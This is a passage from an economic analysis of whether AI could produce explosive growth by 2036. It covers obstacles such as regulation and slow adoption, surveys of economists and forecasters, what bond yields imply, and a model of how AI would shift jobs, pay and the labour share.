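The best reply is that explosive growth does not need many new ideas, because factories could copy existing machines. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth, whereas automating research alone might not. The growing difficulty of research also doesn't explain the disagreement between the two sides, because Jones and Tonetti, like Erdil and Besiroglu, take their figures for it from the work of Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. If research proved harder than Bloom's estimates suggest, growth from copying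 machines would be steady instead of accelerating, and over ten years the difference would be small.

### Work that stays with people

Some work might stay with people even if AI could do it. Chess programs have beaten the best players for decades, yet people still pay to watch human tournaments. They may also want a human therapist, teacher or priest. Jones and Tonetti mention running a kindergarten class and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night.

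Erdil and Besiroglu think people would insist on a human for 5 to 10 per cent of today's tasks. Even if the share were 25 per cent, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were only a third, output would rise eightfold, which over ten years is 23 per cent a year.

The eightfold rise requires nearly everyone to take up the jobs that remain. If displaced workers such as accountants did not become teachers and carers, output would only double, which is growth of 7 per cent a year over a decade. Training a good therapist takes years, so growth in the first decade may be closer to this lower figure. In the longer run, the preference for human workers seems a weak obstacle to growth because it covers too little of the economy; few people care, for example, who packed their groceries or processed their insurance claim.

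Unreliable AI could have the same effect on a larger scale. If firms cannot trust AI systems to work as intended, they will keep people in charge of important decisions and have them check the results. Erdil and Besiroglu consider it quite plausible that this would prevent explosive growth if it left a quarter of tasks to people and the elasticity were about a third. They think both numbers are pessimistic. But that elasticity is slightly higher than the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, so it does not seem extreme.

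### Regulation and deliberate slowing

Governments could keep people in jobs by law. They could forbid AI from treating patients or arguing in court without human supervision, or interpret copyright so strictly that developers could not train on much of their data. Benjamin Jones raised the possibility of regulation in his 2021 review of Davidson's study.

Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the gains would be too large for governments to give up. England tried to stop the Industrial Revolution from spreading abroad by banning the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery. Smugglers still took machines, blueprints and workers out of the country from the 1780s to the 1840s, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. Erdil and Besiroglu expect efforts to control AI to go more like those to control nuclear weapons, which have had patchy results, than those to restrict nuclear power,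 which have succeeded in many countries.

Their comparison fits the development of AI better than its use. A country can enforce planning and medical licensing rules at home without a treaty, and nobody can build a power station in secret. Planning rules already slow building in most rich countries.

But world growth could be fast even if many countries did not take part. If countries with half of world output grew by 30 per cent a year for a decade and the rest grew by 3 per cent, world growth would average 22 per cent, because the fast half would soon make up most of the total. To keep world growth low, regulation would have to be strict in nearly all large economies, and the income each gave up by regulating would rise every year that its rivals went ahead.

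Governments or companies might also deliberately slow AI down out of fear. The largest training runs need so much computing that inspectors could find them, at least for some years. But developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates for image-recognition software in which the computing needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. At that pace, after three years under a fixed limit, developers could get results that would have needed 5 to 16 times as much computing at the start. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to keep tightening the limit and persuade other governments to do the same.

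Still, a delay of a few years is a lot in a ten-year forecast. A visible disaster could make one much more likely.

### War and catastrophe

War could matter more than several of the nine objections that Erdil and Besiroglu discuss, though they do not include it. A war that closed the chip factories of Taiwan and South Korea would halt much of the AI boom within months, and other countries would need years to replace the factories.

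Bottlenecks make such damage worse. Strengthening most of an economy's links adds little to output, but breaking one can reduce it a lot. Jones therefore expects weak links to delay the benefits of AI, and thinks they may also bring its dangers forward. A criminal using an AI system that was superhuman at programming might break into the financial system or a virology laboratory long before the same system had doubled incomes.

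Recovery from a disaster would not count as explosive growth, because Erdil and Besiroglu require output to be at least 30 per cent above its highest level in any earlier year.

### Which obstacles matter most before 2036?

Erdil and Besiroglu judged how likely each objection was to prevent explosive growth throughout this century, assuming that AI can do most human work. The last two columns of the table cover the next decade and are rougher.

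| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth this century | Main effect | Importance before 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over tasks slowly | unlikely | delay | very large |
| Shortages of energy, land or equipment | unlikely | delay and slower growth | large |
| Regulation | unlikely | delay | large |
| Unreliable AI | unlikely | delay and a smaller total gain | large |
| Statistics miss the growth | unlikely | lower measured growth | small |
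| Ideas become too hard to find | very unlikely | slower growth later | small |
| People prefer human services | very unlikely | smaller total gain | small |
| Ultimate physical limits | very unlikely | limit on total output | none |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | very unlikely | none by itself | a reason for caution |

Objections that are each unlikely to hold can still matter when combined. If each of the nine had an independent one-in-ten chance of preventing explosive growth, there would be a 61 per cent chance that at least one would do so. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the chances are not independent. If AI turns out to be very good at solving problems, it will help with energy shortages, slow experiments and unreliable software, so the objections would tend to fail together. This is partly why they thought explosive growth was about as likely as not, given nearly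 full automation.

Slow automation is a stronger objection to very fast growth in the next ten years than to very fast growth this century. They consider 30 to 40 years the longest plausible gap between AI's first noticeable effect on growth and full automation. If output rose ten-thousandfold over 40 years, growth would average 26 per cent a year, so they are right that such a gap would hardly rule out very fast growth this century. But most of the rise would come near the end, when AI took over the last and most valuable tasks. If a 40-year transition began today, growth in 2036 could still be only a few per cent a year.

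Even a short delay would greatly lower average growth over the decade. Suppose world output grows by 3 per cent a year until AI can do nearly all work, and by 30 per cent a year from then on. If the change came four years into the decade, growth would average 18 per cent a year and output would end up 5.4 times as large. If regulation, a shortage of power stations or a deliberate slowdown delayed it by three years, growth would average about 10 per cent a year and output would end up 2.7 times as large.

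## What do economists, forecasters and financial markets expect?

Economists mostly expect AI to become much more capable by 2030 and US growth to stay close to its recent rate. The fullest evidence is a survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, it covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 401 members of the public, and 38 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. All the forecasts are for the United States.

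Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the questions. But only about 3 per cent of the invited experts finished the survey, and only two of the 69 economists came from the organisers' list of well-known names.

### Three scenarios for AI

Karger and colleagues described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030. Under slow progress, AI is a useful assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take a person a day. Under moderate progress, it can do almost all programming jobs that would take a person five days, robots wash dishes as fast as people do, and driverless taxis can go wherever a human driver can. Under rapid progress, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

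AI counted as able to do a task only if it could do so as cheaply and reliably as a person. Respondents did not have to assume that firms would use AI this way.

| Average probability for 2030 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| AI experts | 38% | 46% | 16% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| General public | 41% | 41% | 18% |

The groups broadly agree about growth over the next few years, and differ only in long-run forecasts that assume rapid AI progress. The table gives median forecasts of annual growth in US output. In the last column, the 80 per cent interval runs from the median answer for a bad outcome (a one-in-ten chance of slower growth) to the median answer for a good one (a one-in-ten chance of faster growth).

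| | 2025–29 | 2045–49 | 2025–29, rapid progress | 2045–49, rapid progress | 80% interval for 2045–49, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0 to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3 to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0 to 7.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5 to 7.1% |

The economists' forecast of 2.5 per cent for 2025–29 is higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected, and those eight were between 1.9 and 2.1 per cent. So most economists expect AI to raise growth somewhat. They expect total factor productivity to grow by 1.2 per cent a year in the late 2020s and 1.5 per cent in the late 2040s, compared with about 1 per cent now. If AI progresses rapidly, they expect 2.0 and 2.5 per cent.

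Computer scientists expect faster growth than economists do. A separate panel answered similar questions in February 2026. Its median forecast for growth in 2025–29 under rapid AI progress was 5.0 per cent among the 51 computer scientists and 3.0 per cent among the economists.

### Work and the labour share

The forecasts for work change more than those for growth. At the start of 2025, 62.6 per cent of American adults had a job or were looking for one (the participation rate). Economists expect this to fall to 61 per cent in 2030 and 58.3 per cent in 2050. Under rapid progress, they expect about 59 per cent in 2030 and 55 per cent in 2050, with an 80 per cent interval of 45.5 to 61 for 2050. The other groups' median forecasts for 2050 under rapid progress are similar, at 54 per cent for AI experts, 54.6 for superforecasters and 57.7 for the public.

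Much of the decline would happen without AI, because the population is ageing. To separate the two causes, Karger and colleagues compared the economists' forecasts for 2050 under rapid and slow AI progress. The gap is 4.2 percentage points, or about 11 million people, which they round to 10 million lost jobs.

Economists expect unemployment of only 6 per cent in 2050 even under rapid progress. This is consistent with the fall in participation, because people who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed.

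Economists also expect workers to receive a smaller share of US income. They forecast that the labour share will fall from 55.5 per cent to 54.3 per cent in 2030 and 50 per cent in 2050. If AI progresses rapidly, they expect it to fall to 52 per cent in 2030 and 45 per cent in 2050, while AI experts expect 40 per cent in 2050.

### Great capability, ordinary growth

It seems odd to give a 61 per cent chance to moderate or rapid progress and still forecast growth of 2.5 per cent. The arithmetic is consistent, though. For 2025–29, the economists' median forecasts are 2.0 per cent under slow progress, 2.6 under moderate and 3.3 under rapid. Weighting these by the probabilities gives:

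0.39 × 2.0 + 0.47 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5

Even an economist who became certain of rapid AI progress would therefore raise the forecast only to 3.3 per cent. It is unclear why economists expect such capable AI to add so little to growth.

The forecast for the years to 2029 is easy to explain, because that period ends before AI reaches the level the scenarios describe for the end of 2030. The forecast of 3.5 per cent for the late 2040s is harder to explain, because firms would by then have had 15 to 20 years to use machines that surpass people at most tasks.

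Economists' most common reason was slow and uneven adoption. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing, trade wars, lower immigration, and the time it takes to build power stations and data centres. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the survey, some doubted that any developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has. Others thought rapid AI progress might itself reduce output by causing unrest or leading many people to stop working.

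The argument against the economists' forecast is that it implies very little use of AI. The Institute calculates that US output in 2050 would be $54.7 trillion under rapid progress, 25 per cent more than the $43.7 trillion in the economists' main forecast. The formula for free tasks in the previous section implies that AI could produce this gain by making an extra 11 to 14 per cent of today's work free, if the displaced workers moved to other jobs. If they all stopped working, the figure would be 20 to 41 per cent, but the economists expect most of them to keep working. AI can do most work in the rapid scenario, so for the forecast to be right, firms would have to leave most of its abilities unused for two decades.

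The forecast also conflicts with Erdil and Besiroglu's view that growth of 30 per cent a year was about as likely as not this century if AI could do nearly everything. The median economist gives only a one-in-ten chance of growth above 7 per cent in the late 2040s if AI progresses rapidly.

Some of the conflict may come from how respondents interpreted the scenario. Those who departed from it in their written answers usually assumed that robots would improve more slowly than it described. Less capable robots would leave bottlenecks in manual work, which would hold growth down. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that respondents may have stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently.

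Another possibility is that output statistics would miss much of the change. Philip Trammell, who helped write the survey paper, argues that GDP is a poor guide to which of several possible technological futures would leave people better off (Trammell, in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*). This could explain why an economist might expect great changes in daily life but modest GDP growth. It does less to explain the forecasts for jobs, because statisticians can count jobs whatever happens to prices.

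On balance, the economists' forecast for 2030 is reasonable, but their forecast for 2050 would require AI to be adopted slowly even compared with electricity.

### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about economics?

Karger and colleagues split the variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into its sources. More than 80 per cent comes from each economist's own uncertainty, 16 per cent from disagreement about what AI of a given ability would do to growth, and only 0.3 per cent from disagreement about how fast AI will progress. This contradicts Cunningham's argument that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about how fast AI will improve.

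Differences between scenarios account for just 5 per cent of the variation because these economists think AI capability makes little difference to growth. Their forecasts for slow and rapid progress differ by only 1.3 percentage points. If they had expected growth of 15 per cent under rapid progress, with the same odds for each scenario and the same uncertainty within each, the share would be about 90 per cent.

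### What medians hide

A median forecast can stay the same even when the chance of an extreme result rises a lot. Suppose everyone is sure that AI will raise growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year, and thinks the change is equally likely to come in any of the next 50 years. The median forecast for growth ten years from now would be 2 per cent, even though there is a one-in-five chance that growth will already be 10 per cent.

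The 80 per cent intervals can also leave out extreme results. An economist who gave rapid progress a 14 per cent chance, and thought it would lead to explosive growth half the time, could still report an ordinary overall median and interval.

Karger and colleagues roughly estimate the chance of very fast growth by combining individual answers into a distribution. The economists' answers imply about a 1 per cent chance overall that growth will exceed 10 per cent a year in the late 2040s, and a 5 per cent chance under rapid progress. The AI experts' answers imply 1.4 and 10.4 per cent. These figures depend on fitting a bell curve to the three numbers each person gave, an assumption that makes extreme growth look unlikely. The researchers did not ask anyone directly for the chance of 30 per cent growth.

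Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can predict future events, show a similar pattern. As of October 2025, its users expected AI to progress rapidly but economic variables to stay fairly flat, according to Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*. He notes that uncertainty about timing or disagreement between forecasters could produce a smooth path without forecasters expecting small effects.

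Bets can reveal more about how likely people think extreme outcomes are. In July 2025 the economist Bryan Caplan agreed to pay Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, $5,000 if world output reaches at least four times its 2024 level, or falls to half of it or less, in any year up to 2044 (Caplan, *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*). Otherwise Karnofsky pays $1,000. Quadrupling in 20 years would take average growth of 7.2 per cent a year. At these odds the bet is worth taking for Karnofsky if he thinks the combined chance of these outcomes is above one in six, and for Caplan if he thinks it is lower.

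### What has changed since the survey?

AI research has moved quickly since February 2026. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, as Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse*. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. That month AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

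These results make the research part of the rapid scenario look much more likely than it did during the survey. They provide little evidence about robots or how quickly firms will adopt AI.

Forecasts of AI's abilities still differ widely. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), every contributing forecaster thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports much later dates for a broader milestone, AI that beats nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert expected this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming that it happens this century.

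Part of the gap comes from using different milestones, since AI could take over AI research long before it became better than most lawyers, architects and managers. The Institute also polled its panel in April and May, before the proofs that appeared in the autumn.

An early arrival date for capable AI makes a large difference to expected growth only if the AI is also expected to have large effects. Suppose that AI able to do nearly all office and research work arrives in 2028, and that US growth rises from 2.5 to 10 per cent a year in 2030, the rate Sevilla guessed for automating remote work. Growth would then average 6.9 per cent a year over the decade from 2026. If growth rose only to 3.5 per cent, as the economists expect under rapid progress, the average would be 3.1 per cent. If the AI arrived in 2047 instead, the decade's average would be 2.5 per cent in either case.

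This may be why economic forecasts have hardly moved. If the economists now gave rapid progress a 50 per cent chance, moderate progress 40 per cent and slow progress 10 per cent, their growth forecast would rise only from 2.5 to 2.9 per cent. The panel that answered in February 2026 gave rapid progress higher odds than respondents to the main survey did, but its growth forecasts were about the same.

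Wall Street firms expect US growth of 1.9 to 2.5 per cent in 2027, down from 2.6 per cent in 2026, as AI investment rises more slowly, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades*.

Economists sound more optimistic when they aren't asked for a growth rate. In September 2026, 69 per cent of the chief economists surveyed by the World Economic Forum expected AI to bring meaningful productivity gains within a year, according to ANI's *AI adoption set to accelerate* (2026). In a Financial Times survey of 94 economists, 54 per cent thought AI would significantly raise growth in many or nearly all of the G20 economies over the next ten years, according to 聯合新聞網's *金融時報調查：未來10年AI帶動全球經濟 不致造成大規模失業*. Neither result conflicts with the survey by Karger and colleagues, because an extra half a percentage point a year could count as "meaningful" or "significant".

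### What the leaders of AI companies predict

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has predicted that US growth will rise to between 10 and 15 per cent a year, according to The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (October 2026). Elon Musk expects AI to push US growth above 4 per cent in 2027. Musk's prediction will be easier to check because it covers a single year and is well above every Wall Street forecast in the range given earlier.

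Reports sometimes present scenarios as predictions. In October 2026 Jack Clark, another founder of Anthropic, said that US output could reach $44 trillion by 2030. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* explains that this figure comes from the most extreme of three scenarios that Anthropic's economists built.

| Anthropic scenario | US output in 2030, at 2025 prices | Compared with no AI |
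|---|---|---|
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | 32.4% higher |

In the extreme scenario, AI does nearly all office and research work by itself, and firms adopt it very quickly. Annual growth reaches 15 per cent only towards the end of the period. A gain of 32 per cent spread over five years adds about 6 percentage points to annual growth.

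Leaders of AI companies have seen models that outsiders haven't, so their views on what AI will be able to do deserve some weight. But they have no such advantage in judging how fast hospitals or builders will change, and they benefit when investors expect rapid growth.

An Oxford academic writing in the Korea Times calls the predictions an illusion. He argues that even if AI doubled productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, US output would rise by only 20 per cent. Spread over ten years, that rise would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth and nearly double the present rate, so his argument is reasonable against growth of 15 per cent but weak against a boom.

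### What interest rates should reveal

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today. If many people saved less, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract savings. So real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise when investors expect fast growth.

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) reports their finding that real rates tend to be higher in countries where people expect faster growth. They also point out that fear of extinction would raise rates, since people who doubt they will be alive have little reason to save. High rates could therefore reflect either expected growth or fear of extinction.

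The standard formula is:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + *γ* × expected growth of consumption − allowance for uncertainty

Here *γ* (gamma) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If *γ* is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and an extra percentage point of expected growth raises the real interest rate by one point. If *γ* is 2, the dollar is worth a quarter as much, and the rate rises by two points.

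Small chances of explosive growth affect the ten-year real rate less than the formula might suggest. A bond pays the same amount whatever happens, and that amount would matter little to people who had become fourteen times richer. Investors therefore value bonds almost entirely for what they pay if growth stays ordinary. The next table shows the effect if *γ* is 1 and consumption otherwise grows by 2 per cent a year.

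| Chance of ten years of 30 per cent growth | Rise in the ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points |
| 10% | 1.0 points |
| 33% | 3.8 points |
| 50% | 6.4 points |

### What do current rates imply?

Chow and his colleagues argue that real interest rates would rise if investors expected transformative AI. In October 2025 Cunningham wrote that rates had not risen as this argument would predict, but they have risen since. The yield on ten-year US government bonds was about 5.18 per cent in early October 2026, more than double its average for 2017–19, according to Morningstar's *What’s Actually Driving Bond Yields Higher*. Almost all of this year's rise came from real yields.

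The 30-year yield was 5.43 per cent on 15 October, according to *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026). Investors expected inflation of about 2.3 per cent over the life of these bonds, which leaves a real yield of about 3.1 per cent.

If the chance of explosive growth or extinction accounted for a full percentage point of real yields, that chance would be about 1 per cent a year, or 10 per cent over a decade. If investors thought explosive growth by 2036 was as likely as not, real yields should be several percentage points higher. Bond prices are therefore good evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth, but investors could still give it a 5 or even 10 per cent chance.

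Part of the rise is probably related to AI. A strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank thinks investors may expect a productivity boom (Yasmin, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*, Reuters, 2026). But AI can raise rates even without that expectation. Companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, which pushes rates up now, whereas productivity gains take time, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026).

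The pattern of yields fits the borrowing explanation better. Over the year the two-year yield rose by 1.17 percentage points and the 30-year yield by 0.49. If investors expected growth to take off several years from now, long-term yields should have risen more than short-term ones. Between July and October, professional forecasters also raised their forecast for the ten-year yield at the end of 2026 from 4.4 to 5.1 per cent but barely changed their growth forecasts, according to Mint's *Why economists think higher bond yields are here to stay*. Morningstar expects the ten-year yield to fall back to 3.5 per cent by 2029, because it thinks either AI will eliminate jobs or disappointed companies will cut their spending on it.

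In a 2021 study, William Nordhaus also checked whether growth was already speeding up and whether the owners of capital were receiving a rising share of income. Both should be happening if machines were about to cause explosive growth. He found little evidence of either, according to Cunningham. The study predates ChatGPT, so it doesn't cover today's AI, but both signs are still worth watching.

### How bond yields react to new AI models

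Andrews and Farboodi tried to isolate the effect of AI by looking at US bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which Metaculus users expected general AI to arrive sooner. If good news about AI had raised growth expectations, yields should have risen.

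Taken at face value, the standard formula with a *γ* of 2 implies that the average release lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points. Investors may instead have come to think that both extinction and unlimited abundance were less likely. It is not obvious why better AI would lead them to either conclusion.

The effect may also be smaller than it looks. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, notes that the falls in yields would add up to an implausibly large 1.5 percentage points over 2023 and 2024. He expanded the sample to 47 releases by adding open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around releases of closed models and rose by about as much around releases of open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. Companies in the two groups may have released their models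 under different market conditions, in which case AI might not explain either movement.

Yields could fall even if investors expected AI to raise growth. PIMCO's *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates* argues that people who fear for their jobs may save more as a precaution, though Andrews and Farboodi found that uncertainty played little part in their results. Faster growth would also bring in more tax revenue, making government bonds safer and therefore more attractive at a low yield.

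Share prices are even harder to interpret. Faster growth should raise companies' profits, but it should also raise interest rates, which make future profits worth less today. A rise in AI companies' share prices could also mean that investors expect them to take business from other firms, with little effect on total output.

The most important objection is that the formula treats everyone as one person with an average income. If most of the gains from AI went to wealthy households, which save more of what they earn, demand for safe investments would rise, and real rates could stay low while output grew fast. Dolan reports in *Bond yields may finally be baking in an AI world* that Dario Perkins, an economist at TS Lombard, found that estimates of the normal real interest rate have tended to fall along with workers' share of income. Perkins concludes that yields are unlikely to stay high unless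 that share recovers. Low real rates in the 2030s could therefore mean either that AI had done little for growth or that it had raised growth a great deal while doing very little for wages.

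## How do faster growth and job loss depend on each other?

Automation raises output, but it also moves income from workers to the owners of machines. Suppose a firm pays people $100 to check a batch of invoices, then finds software that can do it for $80. If the people find equally valuable work elsewhere, the economy gains $20. But workers lose $100 of pay for checking invoices, and the owners of the software gain $80. If the software cost $10 instead, the economy would gain $90, and the pay lost on that task would still be $100.

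When machines take over more tasks, workers lose more pay on those tasks, but how much the economy gains depends on how cheap the machines are. Rapid growth and heavy losses for workers are likely to occur together because both require a lot of automation, but the ratio between them can vary. Workers fare worst under what Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call "so-so" technology, which replaces many people and saves little money.

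Jobs, pay and the labour share can also move separately. The table shows how an imaginary economy of 100 workers might change.

| | People in work | Average pay | Output | Labour share | Total labour spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | $60,000 | $10 million | 60% | $6.0 million |
| Some lose their jobs, the rest earn more | 90 | $72,000 | $12 million | 54% | $6.5 million |
| Pay falls, nobody loses a job | 100 | $54,000 | $10 million | 54% | $5.4 million |
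| Owners of capital get all the growth | 100 | $60,000 | $12 million | 50% | $6.0 million |

The labour share falls furthest in the last row, even though no one in that row loses a job or takes a pay cut. Employers spend more on labour in only one row, which is also the only row with job losses.

### How the Anthropic Institute's model works

The Anthropic Institute's model, which Korinek and colleagues published in September 2026, calculates growth, jobs and pay together. It covers the United States up to the start of 2030 and is the source of the $44 trillion figure for US output. Korinek and colleagues describe modest, substantial and extreme scenarios but don't assign them probabilities.

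An AI developer published this model, and such a company may benefit if people expect AI to transform the economy. But the inputs are public, and anyone can change them in an online version. Acemoglu and other economists commented on a draft, though they were under no obligation to endorse its conclusions, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

The model divides workers into two groups. About 62 per cent are in cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. The rest include builders, drivers, cleaners and care assistants. The model assumes that AI can do or speed up only cognitive work and that there are no advanced robots. The main inputs are as follows.

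| Input for the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which firms use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Rise in productivity where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work that it does without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 that AI takes over | 50 | 25 | 0 |

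Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all work for which firms use AI, which is 4, 12 or 30 per cent. In mid-2026 this share was only 1.4 per cent, because AI could affect 14 per cent of work and firms used it for about a tenth of that. Even the substantial scenario requires this share to grow more than eightfold in three and a half years.

The model then calculates the productivity gain using Hulten's theorem, as the task-based estimates do. In the substantial scenario, total factor productivity rises by about 3 per cent (0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45), where 0.6 is labour's share of income and 0.45 is the gain on each task, expressed as a logarithm.

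The labour share, unlike productivity, depends on whether AI replaces workers or only helps them. In the substantial scenario, AI is used for 12 per cent of human work and does three-quarters of that without a person, so machines take over 9 per cent of human work. New tasks for people offset a quarter of that loss, leaving a net loss of 6.75 per cent. Reducing a labour share of 60 per cent by that proportion gives 56.0 per cent, compared with 56.1 per cent in the full model. In the extreme scenario, the same shortcut gives 43.8 per cent and the full model gives 45.2 per cent. The shortcut's estimates are slightly too low because it ignores the Baumol effect, which raises spending on the work that people still do.

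Pay also depends on how easily the supply of capital, such as machines, can grow. Korinek and colleagues assume that when the return on capital rises by 1 per cent, the amount of capital rises by 3 per cent. Because the supply of capital is limited, its owners can charge more for it, and average pay in the substantial scenario is 2.1 per cent higher than without AI. If capital were available without limit at its old price, workers would eventually get the whole productivity gain, and average pay would be 5.6 per cent higher.

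Finally, people who lose cognitive jobs have to find other work. Some would lose their jobs even if AI only helped workers. When AI makes a task cheaper, customers buy more of it, but in this model the extra demand uses up only half of the working time saved.

Changing occupation is slow. In normal times only about one in seven unemployed Americans who find a job moves between cognitive and other work. Unemployed sales and office workers take a job outside cognitive work 28 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for managers and professionals. Korinek and colleagues estimate from such data that looking for work in the other group is normally 17 per cent as effective as looking in one's own. They lower this to 8 per cent in the substantial scenario and 4 per cent in the extreme one, because so many people would be looking at once. These lower figures are largely guesses, since AI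 has not yet put large numbers of people out of work.

### Much faster growth, but no more pay

The table shows the results for the start of 2030. The growth rates cover the previous twelve months, and the last four rows compare each scenario with the no-AI path.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
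| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Average pay of those in work | 0 | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in all other jobs | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Total labour income | 0 | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |

In the extreme scenario, output and unemployment both rise sharply, and unemployment exceeds the peak it reached after the 2008 financial crisis. In an ordinary recession, by contrast, unemployment rises because output falls.

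Total labour income hardly changes in any of the scenarios. In the extreme scenario, output is 1.32 times what it would have been without AI, and workers get 45 per cent of it. That equals about 60 per cent of output without AI (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60), which is almost exactly what workers would have received without AI. Capital income is 81 per cent higher than it would have been.

In the model, higher output comes with a lower labour share, and their effects on labour income cancel out. A forecaster who treated the two as unrelated would therefore exaggerate the range of possible labour income. It would be 32 per cent higher than without AI if the extreme scenario's output were combined with a 60 per cent labour share, and 25 per cent lower if ordinary output were combined with a 45 per cent share.

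Although total spending on labour stays flat, a large amount shifts between workers. Employers spend 31 per cent less on cognitive workers than they would without AI, and increase spending on everyone else by nearly the same amount. Korinek and colleagues calculate that making up the cognitive workers' loss would cost about 9 per cent of GDP a year, roughly as much as the US spends on Social Security and Medicare together. The economy could afford this, but they point out that no government has ever made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology.

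The large rise in pay outside cognitive work depends on leaving robots out of the analysis. An economy with abundant designers, planners and accountants would need many more builders, who would be scarce. If robots could do the building, these workers would no longer be scarce, and nothing would offset the fall in pay for cognitive work. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely for this reason, so it would be a mistake to extend their results to 2036.

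Some economists who read the draft thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what AI was already doing. Some doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. For example, law firms might hire more lawyers if cheaper legal advice led people to buy several times as much of it.

### What if machines are scarce?

The near-perfect cancellation in the extreme scenario is a coincidence. Korinek and colleagues reran the model with capital harder or easier to obtain. The table shows labour income in each case, calculated as output times the labour share, compared with the no-AI path.

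| Extra capital when its return rises by 1% | Output, extreme | Labour share, extreme | Labour income, extreme | Labour income, substantial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21% | 41.2% | −17% | −2% |
| 3% (main version) | +32% | 45.2% | about 0 | +1% |
| 6% | +37% | 46.9% | +7% | +3% |
| Unlimited | +43% | 49.1% | +17% | +5% |

The amount of AI is the same in every row. The no-AI path rises by about 7 per cent between mid-2026 and 2030, so a result of "about 0" still means workers as a group earn more than they do now. In the top row, labour income would be about 11 per cent below today's level.

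Faster growth can be good or bad for workers, depending on its cause. If growth is faster because AI takes over more tasks, the labour share falls. If it is faster because firms can build machines more easily, output and the labour share are both higher. A growth forecast alone is not enough to tell which is happening.

Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their main version allows for more capital than five years of saving at past rates would provide. They justify this by noting that investors worldwide pay for computing hardware and that firms can install it in a year or two.

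Even so, the amounts of investment look implausible. In the extreme scenario, the US has 56 per cent more capital in 2030 than it would have had without AI. The model starts with capital worth about three and a half years of output, so the extra capital would be worth roughly $65 trillion. To install nearly all of it in three and a half years, firms would have to spend more than half of today's US output each year on top of their normal investment. That annual spending is about 25 times what the five largest technology companies may spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. Even the version with scarce capital would take about a third of US output each year.

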